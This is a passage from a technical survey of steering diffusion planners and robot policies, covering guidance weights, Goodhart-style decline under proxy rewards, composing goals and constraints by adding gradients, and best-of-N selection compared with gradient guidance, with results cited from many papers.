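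The advantage is zero at that border. If it rises with distance from the border, a larger w favors better actions even though the label doesn't distinguish them. Suppose actions range evenly from −1 to 1 and each action's advantage equals its value. The ideal policy samples evenly between 0 and 1, with an average advantage of 0.5 for every positive w. Guidance shifts the samples toward 1, so the average advantage rises. If the advantage instead peaked at 0.3 and fell toward 1, strong guidance would move samples past the best actions. This overshoot and the unreliable predictions at the edge of the data could together explain why CFGRL's performance declines beyond a certain weight on some tasks.

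This explanation is an inference from work on images and simple distributions, and Frans and colleagues do not report it. Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem covers two equally common classes on mirrored intervals, and a robot's good and bad actions are unlikely to be arranged so neatly. Network errors, or the 16 fairly large steps that CFGRL takes to produce an action, could also make w matter. Running guidance with exact predictions on a task with known advantages would separate these causes, because only the effect of the gap would remain as the steps became smaller.

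## What happens as guidance gets stronger

A guided sampler can overshoot its target even when the reward is correct. In practice the reward is usually a proxy, so plans can get worse as the guidance weight rises, even if the planner samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution. The divergence of the steered distribution from the prior, D(steered ‖ prior), is a natural measure of the optimization pressure on a planner.

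### The guidance weight as a dial

For an exact tilt, the pressure is

D(tilt ‖ prior) = λ · (average of r under the tilt) − log Z

The derivative of the pressure with respect to λ is λ times the variance of r under the tilted distribution. This is never negative, so raising the weight never lowers the pressure, but the size of the increase varies. On the delivery robot's four plans, weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 give pressures of 1.2, 4.3 and 4.6 nats. Going from 1 to 2 adds little because plan D already has nearly all the probability at 1. If the returns instead follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the pressure is λ²σ²/2, so doubling the weight quadruples it. Moving to a dataset whose returns have twice the standard deviation also quadruples the pressure if the weight stays the same.

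The guidance weight is therefore a reasonable way to adjust a single planner with a fixed reward and sampler, but a poor way to compare different planners. It also fails when the condition is either met or not met, because the ideal pressure is then the same at every positive weight.

### Three sources of decline

Given Goodhart's law, we can expect the true return to fall at some point as guidance gets stronger. This can happen for at least three reasons. The proxy may be wrong about some plans, as the scanner is about plan D. The proxy may also be a network with no training examples near the plans that guidance reaches. For example, if a return predictor was trained only on routes that deliver up to four parcels, its estimate for a twelve-parcel route is an extrapolation. Or the plan may become physically impossible, like a route through a wall, which makes its predicted return meaningless.

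These failures need different remedies. More varied training data would improve the predictor's estimate for twelve parcels, and a feasibility check would catch the route through the wall. Neither would rule out the scanner trick, because robots have carried it out and it gets a high scanner score every time.

### Diversity and fidelity in image models

A version of this pattern appeared first in image generators. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol found that a larger weight on the classifier's gradient made images more recognizable as members of their class but less varied. Ho and Salimans found the same trade-off when they guided generation without a classifier. In their experiments, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the images with confidence, was best at weights of 5 or more. FID, which also reflects lost variety, was best at a weight of 1.1 or 1.3, depending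 on the dataset, and got worse at higher weights.

A developer who tuned the guidance weight by the Inception score would have chosen a weight far above the one with the best FID. But much of what the images lost at that higher weight was variety, which a planner can often do without, since a robot needs only one good route.

### Rising and falling returns in planners

The clearest evidence for planners comes from *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025). Its method learns which starting noise to use, leaving the diffusion planner and its sampling steps unchanged. A small network outputs the mean and spread of the noise for the current state, and is trained to favor noise that produces plans with a high estimated return. A KL penalty with strength α keeps the noise distribution close to the standard Gaussian.

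If the sampler is deterministic and reversible, each plan corresponds to exactly one starting noise, so the divergence between the two noise distributions equals the divergence between the two distributions of plans. This makes the divergence easy to compute, which it normally isn't for a diffusion model. (Ki and colleagues penalize D(prior ‖ steered), the reverse of the measure above, but both grow as the noise moves away from the standard Gaussian.)

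They trained with several values of α and measured the normalized return in the simulator. Pressure increases from left to right:

| Dataset | α = 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 51.4 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 97.5 | 93.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 50.6 | 52.3 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 61.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 92.8 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 8.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 34.8 | 61.4 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

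On three of these datasets the return rises and then falls, and on HalfCheetah it collapses. In one medium-sized AntMaze task, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 cut the return from 87.8 to 47.0. The best α ranged from 0.001 to 50 across tasks, so a setting that works for one task may not work for another.

The proxy is a learned estimate of a plan's return, and the simulator provides the true return. Ki and colleagues designed the penalty to keep the planner away from unfamiliar plans whose return the estimate exaggerates. Such plans are the most likely cause of the decline. Impossible plans may also contribute, which the table can't rule out because it contains only final returns.

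So a planner's true return can rise and then fall, at least in simulation. But this result comes from varying a penalty during training rather than a weight during sampling. The evidence on sampling weights comes from policies that generate actions, such as CFGRL, whose performance declines on some tasks beyond a certain weight. A direct test, which still seems to be missing, would raise the sampling weight of a fixed planner and plot its predicted and achieved returns.

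### Impossible plans

Lee, Kim and Choi call the distance between a plan and its restored version the restoration gap, and they prove that a suitable cutoff limits both false alarms and misses. For the proof, they assume that the diffusion model's learned gradient is always small on normal plans and clearly larger on infeasible ones, which is much of what a user would want to establish. The empirical support is better. In a large maze, the plans with the largest restoration gaps also earned the lowest returns, and the gap tracked performance more closely than two existing measures of sample quality.

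Steering away from large gaps helped most where Diffuser most often planned through walls. The normalized return rose from 123.5 to 135.4 in the large maze but hardly changed in the smallest one, from 108.6 to 108.8. On block stacking, it rose from 53.3 to 63.3.

The network that predicts the gap is itself a proxy. When Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget, the return fell because guidance led the sampler to plans that the network wrongly rated as restorable. To fix this, they use an attribution map, which shows how much each step of the plan contributes to the prediction. A real flaw should usually involve several consecutive steps, so they penalize maps with abrupt jumps between neighboring entries. With this penalty, the return in the large maze reached 143.9.

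Lee and Choi's projection method, LoMAP, needs no additional network or training, but the planner has to keep its dataset available and search it at every denoising step. LoMAP picks the recorded trajectories closest to an estimate of the clean plan, then adds noise to them to match the current noise level before it projects the plan. Lee and Choi report that this helps particularly in AntMaze. Like the restoration gap, the projection compares a plan only with recorded behavior, so it would remove a route through a wall but leave plan D unchanged.

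### Asking for more than the data contain

In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyze what happens when a user requests ever higher rewards. The developer has many unlabeled examples and a few with noisy reward labels. A model trained on the labeled examples predicts rewards for the rest, and a diffusion model then learns to generate examples for a given reward. The theory assumes that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, that the reward is linear along it, and that points off the surface are penalized.

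They bound the gap between the requested reward a and the average true reward of the samples. It depends on errors in the learned reward, on how far the request shifts the samples from the training data, and on the cost of leaving the surface. A simple case shows how these can combine. Suppose that a request for a earns 0.9a along the surface, because the learned reward points in a slightly wrong direction, and that it also pushes the sample 0.1a off the surface, with a penalty of ten times the squared distance. The true reward is then

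0.9a − 0.1a²

The true reward peaks at about 2 when the user requests 4.5 and returns to zero when the user requests 9. If the samples stayed on the surface, the true reward would keep rising, though never as fast as the requested reward.

In Yuan and colleagues' image experiments, quality deteriorated as the target reward rose from 2 to 10. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) removes the need for a separate reward model, but its bound still includes a coefficient for the shift between the data and the requested reward. Both papers give upper bounds on the shortfall, which allow a decline but don't prove that one must occur.

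A planner's performance can also level off before it declines. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion planner to bid for online advertising, using only recorded trajectories between the 10th and 30th percentiles of return, and then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. Its score, which reflects the number of sales or other conversions and a limit on the cost of each, rose from 65.3 to 74.9, then 77.5, then 77.8. The same kind of planner trained on the full dataset scored 102.0.

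Their explanation is geometric. Let d be the distance from the current plan to the best one, v the push from guidance, and σ the size of the random noise in each of D dimensions. One step changes the average squared distance by

−2d · (part of v that points at the best plan) + |v|² + Dσ²

If c is the cosine of the angle between the push and the right direction, the best length for the push is c·d, and the plan gets closer only if c is greater than σ√D/d. With 768 dimensions, σ = 0.01 and d = 1, c has to exceed 0.28. Yao and colleagues measured a cosine of only 0.11 late in sampling for returns above the training range. At that angle, no guidance weight would bring the plan closer in this example, and a large weight would make it worse because |v|² grows with the square of the weight. This rough model assumes that return depends only on the distance to a single best plan, and it includes noise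 that later denoising steps may remove.

Yao and colleagues overcame the stall by adding a second guidance term that favors unusual trajectories, measured by how poorly a model of the current data reconstructs them. With this term, the planner scored 103.4 after one round and 108.4 after three. Lee, Kim and Choi steer away from nearly the same kind of reconstruction error.

The difference probably lies in the tasks, since an unusual route through a maze often crosses a wall, while a bidder can place an unusual bid. Yao and colleagues also measured unusualness only in features the bidder controls, such as its remaining budget and past bids. When they included market features, the first-round score fell from 103.4 to 94.7. The method depends heavily on an accurate return, because a search for plans that are both rare and highly rated would select plan D for the delivery robot.

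### A threshold instead of a weight

The developers of the robot model π\*0.6 had both dials available and mainly used a threshold. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms. Amin and colleagues first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then improved it on each task with a procedure called Recap:

1. Run the robot on the task. People mark each episode as a success or failure, and in some episodes an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
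2. Train a value network to predict the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action. If the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 1,000 to 930 over the next 50 steps, the robot has gained 20 steps on the prediction, and the advantage is +20.
4. Label an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. Corrections by the operator always count as positive.
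5. Retrain the policy on all the data with the label as a short text input, leaving the label out 30% of the time.
6. Run the robot with the label set to positive, and repeat if necessary.

The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except folding varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Two rounds of 300 episodes without corrections increased the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly slowed at first, then reached twice its original throughput after a second round. Advantage-weighted regression, trained on the same data, had a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly.

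In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from its own attempts.

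CFGRL sets the advantage threshold at zero and tunes the guidance weight. Amin and colleagues found that high weights pushed actions toward the edge of the learned range and made the robot's movements too aggressive. The weight also has no effect on the part of the model that generates discrete tokens. They therefore adjusted the threshold instead, so that about 40% of the robot's own data counted as positive, or 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had taught a reliable but slow policy. They used no extra guidance (w = 1) by default, and moderate weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where it helped.

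With a yes-or-no label, the threshold has a clear meaning that the weight lacks. If a fraction q of the recorded actions in a situation are labeled positive, exact conditioning makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the data, which is 2.5 times for q = 0.4 and ten times for q = 0.1. A quantilizer gives the same guarantee, but here it applies to each decision separately, so it weakens over a long episode. The fraction can also be much smaller in a particular situation than in the whole dataset, which loosens the bound.

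But a threshold is slower to adjust. Changing it requires relabeling the data and retraining, and a strict one leaves few positive examples. A developer can change the weight on a finished model, though this method requires a second network prediction at each sampling step. Amin and colleagues do not report a sweep of the threshold or the weight, so their preference rests on practical experience rather than a published comparison.

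### Schedules, limits and learned weights

Other remedies keep the weight but control it more carefully. The simplest is to clip each guidance step to a maximum length. Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon (2026), in *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models*, point out that the limits in related methods are as delicate to tune as the weight. Clipping also shortens a step without changing its direction, so it would not have helped the bidding planner, whose guidance pointed in a useless direction. Reward damping corrects overshoot when the reward is accurate, but it does not correct errors in the reward.

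Barthakur and colleagues instead learn a separate weight for each sampling step. They run the guided sampler on a small set of examples, measure how badly the results violate the requirement, and adjust the weights to reduce the violation. Training has to trace the effect of each weight through all the later steps. An approximation cuts the computation for this to about a quarter, and using the finished schedule requires no extra computation.

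Learned weights can also lead to over-optimization. On some image tasks, the results began to look less like the true image after a certain point in training, while the procedure was still optimizing for a smaller violation. This typically happened with 100 sampling steps but not with 25. Stopping early prevents it but requires a reliable second measure of quality. The alternative, penalizing large weights, adds another setting to choose.

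Much of the learned schedule's benefit seems to come from starting with weak guidance. When Barthakur and colleagues sharpened low-resolution images in 50 steps, a constant weight gave a perceptual error of 0.409 and the learned schedule gave 0.222. A weight that rose linearly, with one tuned setting, gave 0.224, while one that fell linearly gave 0.521. These tests covered images and physical equations, where the requirement was usually agreement with known measurements. A planner's return estimate is less reliable than such measurements, and a schedule trained to maximize it could learn to exploit its errors.

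## Combining goals and constraints by adding gradients

A robot usually has several requirements at once. It may have to reach a loading bay, keep out of the forklift lane and save enough charge to get home. A diffusion planner can handle such a list with one guidance term per requirement, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

∇ log(q₁(x) · q₂(x)) = ∇ log q₁(x) + ∇ log q₂(x)

Adding the gradients of two log densities is equivalent to multiplying the densities. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes planning this way, as a sum of one energy for plausible trajectories, one for the destination and one for the obstacles. An energy here is a negative log density, up to a constant. Diffuser's return guidance is the case with a single added term.

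### "And", "or" and "not"

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, treat such combinations as logical operations. For "and", they combine a prior with n conditions:

p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) · ∏ᵢ [p(x | cᵢ) / p(x)]

Each conditional density contains the prior p(x), so dividing by p(x) keeps it from being counted once per condition. In practice, the sampler adds one classifier-free guidance term for each condition.

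The formula assumes that the conditions are independent given x. This holds if the plan alone determines whether each condition is met, as with a condition on its last position, but it can fail when chance is involved. Suppose plan A makes two deliveries through the same door, which is open half the time, while plan B makes two unrelated deliveries that each succeed 60% of the time. Plan A completes both deliveries 50% of the time and plan B 36%. Multiplying the separate chances gives 25% for A and 36% for B, so the formula ranks B higher even though A is more likely to complete both deliveries.

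"Or" corresponds to a mixture, the average of the densities. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that gradients alone aren't enough to form a mixture. The gradient of its log density is a weighted average of the components' gradients, and each weight is that component's share of the total density at x. An ordinary diffusion model supplies the gradients but not the shares, so Du and colleagues trained networks that output an energy and differentiated it to get the gradient. They still didn't know the ratio between the components' normalizing constants and assumed it was 1.

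Liu and colleagues implement "not" by dividing by p(c | x), the probability that x has the unwanted property c. The logical complement would multiply by 1 − p(c | x). If two plans have a 1% and a 0.01% chance of entering the forklift lane, the complement weights them almost equally, but division favors the second by a factor of 100. Division therefore means something closer to "as unlike c as possible".

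Negation divides by the density of the unwanted condition, and Du and colleagues soften it by raising that density to the power 0.5. But if a robot's recorded positions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unwanted positions follow one with mean 4 and variance 1, the result still has mean −4, although hardly any recorded positions were near 4. With a power of 1, the result is not a distribution. Liu and colleagues add that a negation can be ill-defined, since the opposite of "dark" could be "bright" or random noise, so they always pair it with a positive condition.

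### Why the sum fails while noise remains

Suppose one requirement puts the robot's final position near 0 and another puts it near 4, each as a Gaussian with variance 1. Their product is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 0.5. After adding noise of variance s, its variance should be 0.5 + s. But each separate Gaussian now has variance 1 + s, and the sum of their gradients is

−x/(1 + s) − (x − 4)/(1 + s) = −(x − 2) / ((1 + s)/2)

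This is the gradient for a variance of (1 + s)/2. At s = 9, that is 5 instead of 9.5. The two variances agree only at s = 0, so the gradient steers the sampler toward a distribution that is too narrow at every other noise level, and the correct gradient at the end can't undo the error. Solving the sampler's equations for this example gives a final variance of 1/3 if the sampler adds fresh noise, and almost zero if it is deterministic.

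The cause is the same as in guidance with a single condition, and it also appears as a failure of conditional independence. A finished plan ends in either the left room or the right one, but a half-finished plan may have a 50% chance of each. Adding the gradients then implies a 25% chance of ending in both, when the true chance is zero.

### Correcting the sampler

Liu and colleagues used the sum without correction. They trained a model on computer-generated images of simple objects, each labeled with the position of one object, and then asked for several positions at once. A classifier found every requested object in place in 86.4% of images for one position, 59.2% for two and 31.4% for three, compared with 70.5%, 28.2% and 7.3% for the best earlier method. If each placement had succeeded independently 86.4% of the time, all three would have succeeded in about 64% of images, so combining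 the conditions caused additional errors.

Du and colleagues address this by taking several corrective steps at each noise level, using Langevin dynamics or a related method that gives the sample momentum. The summed gradients are correct for a sequence of distributions that ends at the true product, so the samples only need enough steps to settle into each one. In the example, the variance would settle at (1 + s)/2 and finish at 0.5. With an energy network, the sampler can also compare the density before and after each move and reject some moves, which corrects the error caused by finite step size.

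On a similar task with five cubes, using an energy network with corrective steps raised the accuracy from 57.4% to 72.7% with the same number of network evaluations. The energy network reached 51.0% without the corrective steps, so the gain came from those steps. With classifier guidance on ImageNet, the combination raised the share of images that a classifier assigned to the requested class from 18.6% to 94.6%, although FID stayed at about 30.5. With an ordinary network, the corrective steps raised that share to 89.9%. The corrective steps can make sampling five times slower, and an energy network doubles the memory and computation.

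*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) lets the samples follow the wrong path and corrects for it with weights. The method runs many samples together. For a plain product, each sample's log weight changes in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients, so the weight rises where the gradients agree and falls where they oppose each other. The sampler then duplicates heavy samples and drops light ones. In the example, the gradients agree below 0 and above 4, so outlying samples gain weight and the variance rises from 1/3 to the correct 1/2.

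Skreta and colleagues used this to design molecules that should bind to two proteins. The product of the two predicted binding strengths averaged 64.3 for an earlier method that averages the gradients, 68.1 with gradients four times as strong, and 75.5 when they added the weights, though results varied widely between protein pairs. For images of two objects in two different colors, the score on an automated check of whether the image matched the prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.28. This test had only eight prompts, and the corrected method used about 64 samples for each distinct image. Without further adjustment, all the images in a batch were nearly identical.

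### When the plain sum is exact

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, identify a case where the summed gradient needs no correction. Each condition controls its own set of coordinates and leaves the rest as they are in a shared background distribution, and the sets are independent of one another. Noise in one set then doesn't affect the others, so the summed gradient is correct at every noise level. An ordinary sampler gives each set the distribution its condition requires, even in combinations that appear in no training example. The two Gaussians don't fit this case because both act on the same coordinate.

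The choice of background can determine whether the combination works. Bradley and colleagues combined models that each place one object at a fixed location. When the background was an empty scene, several objects appeared together, although the results got worse as the number approached nine. When it was the usual choice, an unconditional model that places one object at random, the images often contained no object. In this case, the formula for "and" gives zero density to any image with two objects, because each conditional model does.

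Even a correct product distribution can be hard to sample. The sampler combined yellow objects with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or gray ones, although in theory yellow should combine equally well with any other color. Corrective steps did not help.

### Several goals in one planner

A plan's coordinates are its states and actions at different times. Visiting one place early and another late involves mostly separate coordinates, so these goals should combine fairly well. Reaching a destination and avoiding an obstacle near it involve the same coordinates, so they should combine less well. Neighboring time steps are never independent, because a robot can't jump between distant states.

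Motion planners routinely add such terms. *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning* (2024) adds learned potentials for different constraints and generalizes to new combinations of them. However, its paths are often longer than necessary, and computation grows with each added model. *Adaptive Diffusion Constrained Sampling for Bimanual Robot Manipulation* (2025) does the same for the poses of a two-armed robot. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) assembles long plans from short segments and finds that simple composition leaves out a term that should also move a segment's endpoints when its interior is inconsistent.

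*Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* adds the gradient of the predicted reward to λ times the gradient of the log transition probability, which a learned model estimates. The prior already contains the transition probabilities, so the added term raises them to the power 1 + λ and favors the most predictable transitions. The planner averaged 87.9 on the nine walking-robot datasets, compared with 84.6 for the next best method. Only part of this gain comes from combining the two gradients, because the method also changes how the diffusion model is trained. In an ablation on six datasets, removing the transition term from the guidance lowered the average from 100.3 to 97.7, still above Diffuser's 88.1.

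Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, combine "or" with "not" to steer a robot policy that is already trained. A separate model predicts the outcome z of the robot's actions as a set of image features, and the user supplies images of desired outcomes g⁺ and undesired outcomes g⁻. Guidance follows the gradient of

d = log Σᵢ exp(−|z − gᵢ⁺|²/σ) − log Σⱼ exp(−|z − gⱼ⁻|²/σ)

The first sum is a mixture over the desired outcomes, which is possible here because the distances provide explicit values and not only gradients.

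In a simulated setting with drawers, switches and buttons, DynaGuide produced the requested behavior 70% of the time, 8.7 times as often as the unguided policy. A policy trained to take a goal image was nearly perfect on these tasks, but its success fell below 10% when the images showed only the target object correctly and randomized everything else. DynaGuide did 5.4 times better in that case. DynaGuide also succeeded about 80% of the time when given several desired behaviors, and it avoided undesired ones almost perfectly. With DynaGuide, a real robot arm picked the cup of the requested color in 72.5% of trials.

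With one desired outcome and one undesired outcome in the negative term, the squares cancel and the gradient of d with respect to z is the constant 2(g⁺ − g⁻)/σ. The guidance therefore does not weaken when the predicted outcome reaches the goal, and only the policy's own distribution counteracts it. Strong guidance of any kind can also make the robot's movements incoherent. Du and Song reduce this by repeating each denoising step several times, similar to the corrective steps in image models.

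### Constraints that a reward can't outweigh

All of these terms are soft. Suppose entering the forklift lane subtracts 5 from a plan's log weight and each extra parcel adds 1. A shortcut through the lane that delivers seven more parcels is then about seven times as likely as a safe plan with the same prior probability. A larger penalty only raises the number of extra parcels needed to outweigh it. A hard constraint gives every plan through the lane a weight of zero.

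One way to impose a constraint is projection. In *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024) replace the sample after every update with the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. In a test with simulated motion, a model conditioned on position labels violated the position constraints, while projection eliminated the violations. The method is certain to converge only if the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convergence is therefore not guaranteed when the plan must avoid an obstacle, because the free space around an obstacle is not convex.

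Projection also differs from conditioning. If positions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 and the constraint is x ≥ 1, conditioning gives an average position of 1.53, while projecting finished samples puts 84% of them at x = 1. Christopher and colleagues treat sampling as a search for the most probable plan that meets the constraints, which is closer to maximization than to conditioning.

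*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses barrier functions from control theory. A barrier function b, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin, is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. At each denoising step, b must change at a rate of at least −α(b), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(b) = b, a state with b = 1 can approach the boundary at a rate of at most 1, and a state with b = −2 must move toward safety at a rate of at least 2. Of the changes that meet this condition for every state and constraint, a small optimization problem, called a quadratic program, finds the one closest to the denoiser's original change.

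Xiao and colleagues prove that the planned states are safe, but the proof does not cover the motion between them. Waypoints can also get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle, because a state that becomes safe early in denoising can no longer cross an unsafe region. Two variants therefore allow violations early in denoising but not by the end.

Several planners use constraints to guide sampling and also enforce or check them separately. *D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) guides the sampler with barrier functions, then refines the plan at each denoising step with a conventional controller that enforces the constraints and the robot's dynamics. *Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025) adds one energy per obstacle and applies a separate safety filter afterward. *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024) keeps the constraints soft, because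 hard constraints can leave an optimizer with no solution, and then discards plans that violate them.

### Two goals that no recorded plan satisfies

Suppose every recorded plan ends either at a loading bay or at a charger, and a user asks for a plan that ends at both. The product of the two densities is zero everywhere, so there is no correct distribution to sample. The sampler still returns a plan, because the noisy densities are positive everywhere and their gradients can always be added. At high noise levels, the summed gradient leads to a position between the two goals. The last steps depend on the network's predictions in regions where it has no data, so the plan may end at one goal, between them or somewhere unrelated. Image models show similar results. Liu and colleagues got an object with a dog's fur and a sofa's shape.

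The summed gradient does not indicate whether its terms conflict. The product of two unit-variance Gaussians centered at 0 and 4 has variance 0.5. If the centers are 0 and 40, the variance is the same, and samples would cluster just as tightly around 20. Only the normalizing constant, which measures how much the two densities overlap, reflects the greater conflict. Compared with its value for two identical Gaussians, it is smaller by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, when the centers are 4 apart and e⁴⁰⁰ when they are 40 apart. Gradient-based sampling never computes this constant.

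Skreta and colleagues' weights can recover it. In the Gaussian example, the opposing gradients lower every sample's log weight by 4, which matches the factor of e⁴. Resampling uses only the relative weights within a batch, so this common factor is lost unless the developer records it. It is simpler to check each requirement separately on the finished plan. This works for a location but is less reliable when the requirement is a learned network.

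Hard constraints can make conflicts clearer. If one constraint requires a state to move left and another requires it to move right, the quadratic program has no solution, and the solver reports this. But it detects only contradictions among the constraints it receives. Two stops may be compatible on the map but too far apart for the time available, and the solver would detect this only if it also included the robot's dynamics.

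The user may instead want the robot to visit the loading bay first and then the charger. No recorded plan does this either, but it is possible, and adding the gradients might produce a good new plan. The gradients do not indicate which of the two requests is possible.

Combining goals with "or" is more tolerant of unreachable goals, because a desired outcome far from anything the robot can reach contributes almost nothing to DynaGuide's sum. In tests with movable cubes, some goal images showed arrangements that were impossible in the current scene, which hurt the goal-conditioned policy much more than DynaGuide. However, DynaGuide does not report which goals it has dropped.

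## Sampling many plans and selecting, compared with following gradients

A planner can also leave its sampler unchanged and use best-of-N, which draws N complete plans from the prior, scores each and executes the one with the highest score. Best-of-N needs no gradient, so the scores can come from a simulator, a collision checker or a person.

### The best-of-N distribution

Let F be a plan's quantile, the share of the prior's probability on plans that the scoring function rates no higher. For a plan at quantile F to win, one of the N draws must produce it and the other N − 1 must fall below it, which happens with probability F^(N−1). Any of the N draws can be the winner. If there are no ties, best-of-N therefore samples from

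p(τ) · N · F^(N−1)

With N = 10, the top plan becomes 10 times as likely, a plan at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and the median plan about 50 times less likely. The KL divergence from the prior is the average of log(N · F^(N−1)) over the winning plans. The average of log F for the best of N draws is −1/N, so

D(best-of-N ‖ prior) = log N − (N − 1)/N

Ties can only lower this value, so in general it is an upper bound. The bound grows slowly, from 1.4 nats at N = 10 to 5.9 at N = 1,000.

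For the delivery robot's four plans, best-of-10 selects D if at least one of the ten draws is D, which has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. The table compares best-of-10 with two rules from earlier (figures rounded).

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average measured return | Average true return | KL from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
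| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Tilt, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 5.1 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

Best-of-N and a quantilizer with q = 1/N both cap a plan's probability at N times its prior probability. With N = 10, the quantilizer samples only from the top tenth of plans, but best-of-10 returns a plan outside the top tenth 35% of the time, when all ten draws miss it. The tilt is about as far from the prior as best-of-10 but gives D four times the probability.

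Best-of-N is also an exponential tilt, but with log F as the reward and λ = N − 1, because F^(N−1) = exp((N − 1) · log F). Log F can't exceed zero, so the factor can't exceed N. Like a threshold, best-of-N depends only on how the plans are ranked.

The two tilts coincide when log F increases linearly with the reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that they match exactly only in this case, which requires rewards to have a maximum and the shortfall below it to follow an exponential distribution. The paper also studies texts of m tokens, where each token depends on a limited context and the reward is a sum over neighboring contexts. If N grows as e^(mδ), where δ is the divergence allowed per token, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilt goes to zero as the texts get longer. But with δ = 0.1, a text of 100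 tokens already needs about 22,000 samples, and doubling the length squares that number.

### A comparison across 6,000 planners

Whether selection beats guidance in practice depends on how often the prior produces a good plan. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. Their best planner, Diffusion Veteran, works as follows:

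1. Fix the current state and generate a set of plans, 50 by default, without any guidance. Each plan is a list of future states, usually several time steps apart.
2. Rate the plans with a critic, a network that learned to predict the return of a clean plan.
3. Take the plan with the highest rating, and get the first action from an inverse dynamics model, as in Decision Diffuser.

They then changed one component at a time. Generating actions together with states made little difference in simple mazes, but it lowered the best average from 83.2 to 44.2 in AntMaze and from 83.8 to 58.3 in a simulated kitchen. In eight of nine tasks, a transformer did better than the convolutional U-Net used in earlier planners. Spacing out the planned states helped almost everywhere, since the same number of states then covers more time.

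The results below give each steering method's average normalized return at the spacing that worked best for it.

| Tasks | No guidance | Return gradient | Classifier-free guidance | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 163.6 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 83.8 |

Selection clearly scored highest in both kinds of maze and came second in the kitchen. Guidance did not always beat unguided sampling, even though Lu and colleagues tuned the guidance weight for each task and, for classifier-free guidance, the requested return. They suggest that requesting a fixed return hurts classifier-free guidance because the return still achievable changes during an episode.

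They hypothesize that the tasks differ because selection works better when the data contain many near-optimal plans, as the maze data do, whereas most of the kitchen data are mediocre. The arithmetic supports this. A set of 50 unguided plans includes at least one good plan 92% of the time if 5% of such plans are good, but only 5% of the time if one in a thousand is, so the critic would usually have no good plan to select.

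Three groups of tasks are not much evidence, but a later test with a simulated robot hand also fits the hypothesis. On four datasets from an expert policy, selection averaged 115.4 and classifier-free guidance 111.7. Selection's advantage disappeared on four datasets that mixed human demonstrations with a weaker imitation of them, where it averaged 23.6 and guidance 23.8.

The comparison favors selection in two ways. The fixed components came from the best planner, which used selection, and selection chose from 50 plans while guidance produced only one. But the averages obscure cases where selection lowered scores. With planned states five steps apart in AntMaze, the plan the critic rated highest averaged 29.6, while a single unguided plan averaged 41.4. In one large maze, the figures were 2.6 and 16.8. A critic that ranked plans by their actual returns could not lower the average like this,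 so errors in the critic's ratings probably decided many of the choices.

### Searching over the noise

Best-of-N spends as much computation on hopeless plans as on promising ones. If the sampler is deterministic, each starting noise leads to exactly one output, so a planner can search for good noise instead of drawing it blindly. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compare three ways of doing this for images:

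- Random search draws many noises and keeps the best result, which is best-of-N.
- Local search tries a few noises close to the current best one, moves to the winner and repeats.
- Path search stops partway through denoising, adds fresh noise to the unfinished samples in several different ways, denoises them a little further and keeps the most promising ones.

None of the three requires a gradient. Ma and colleagues found that backpropagating the true gradient through the whole sampler had no significant advantage over local search on ImageNet, even though it used more compute.

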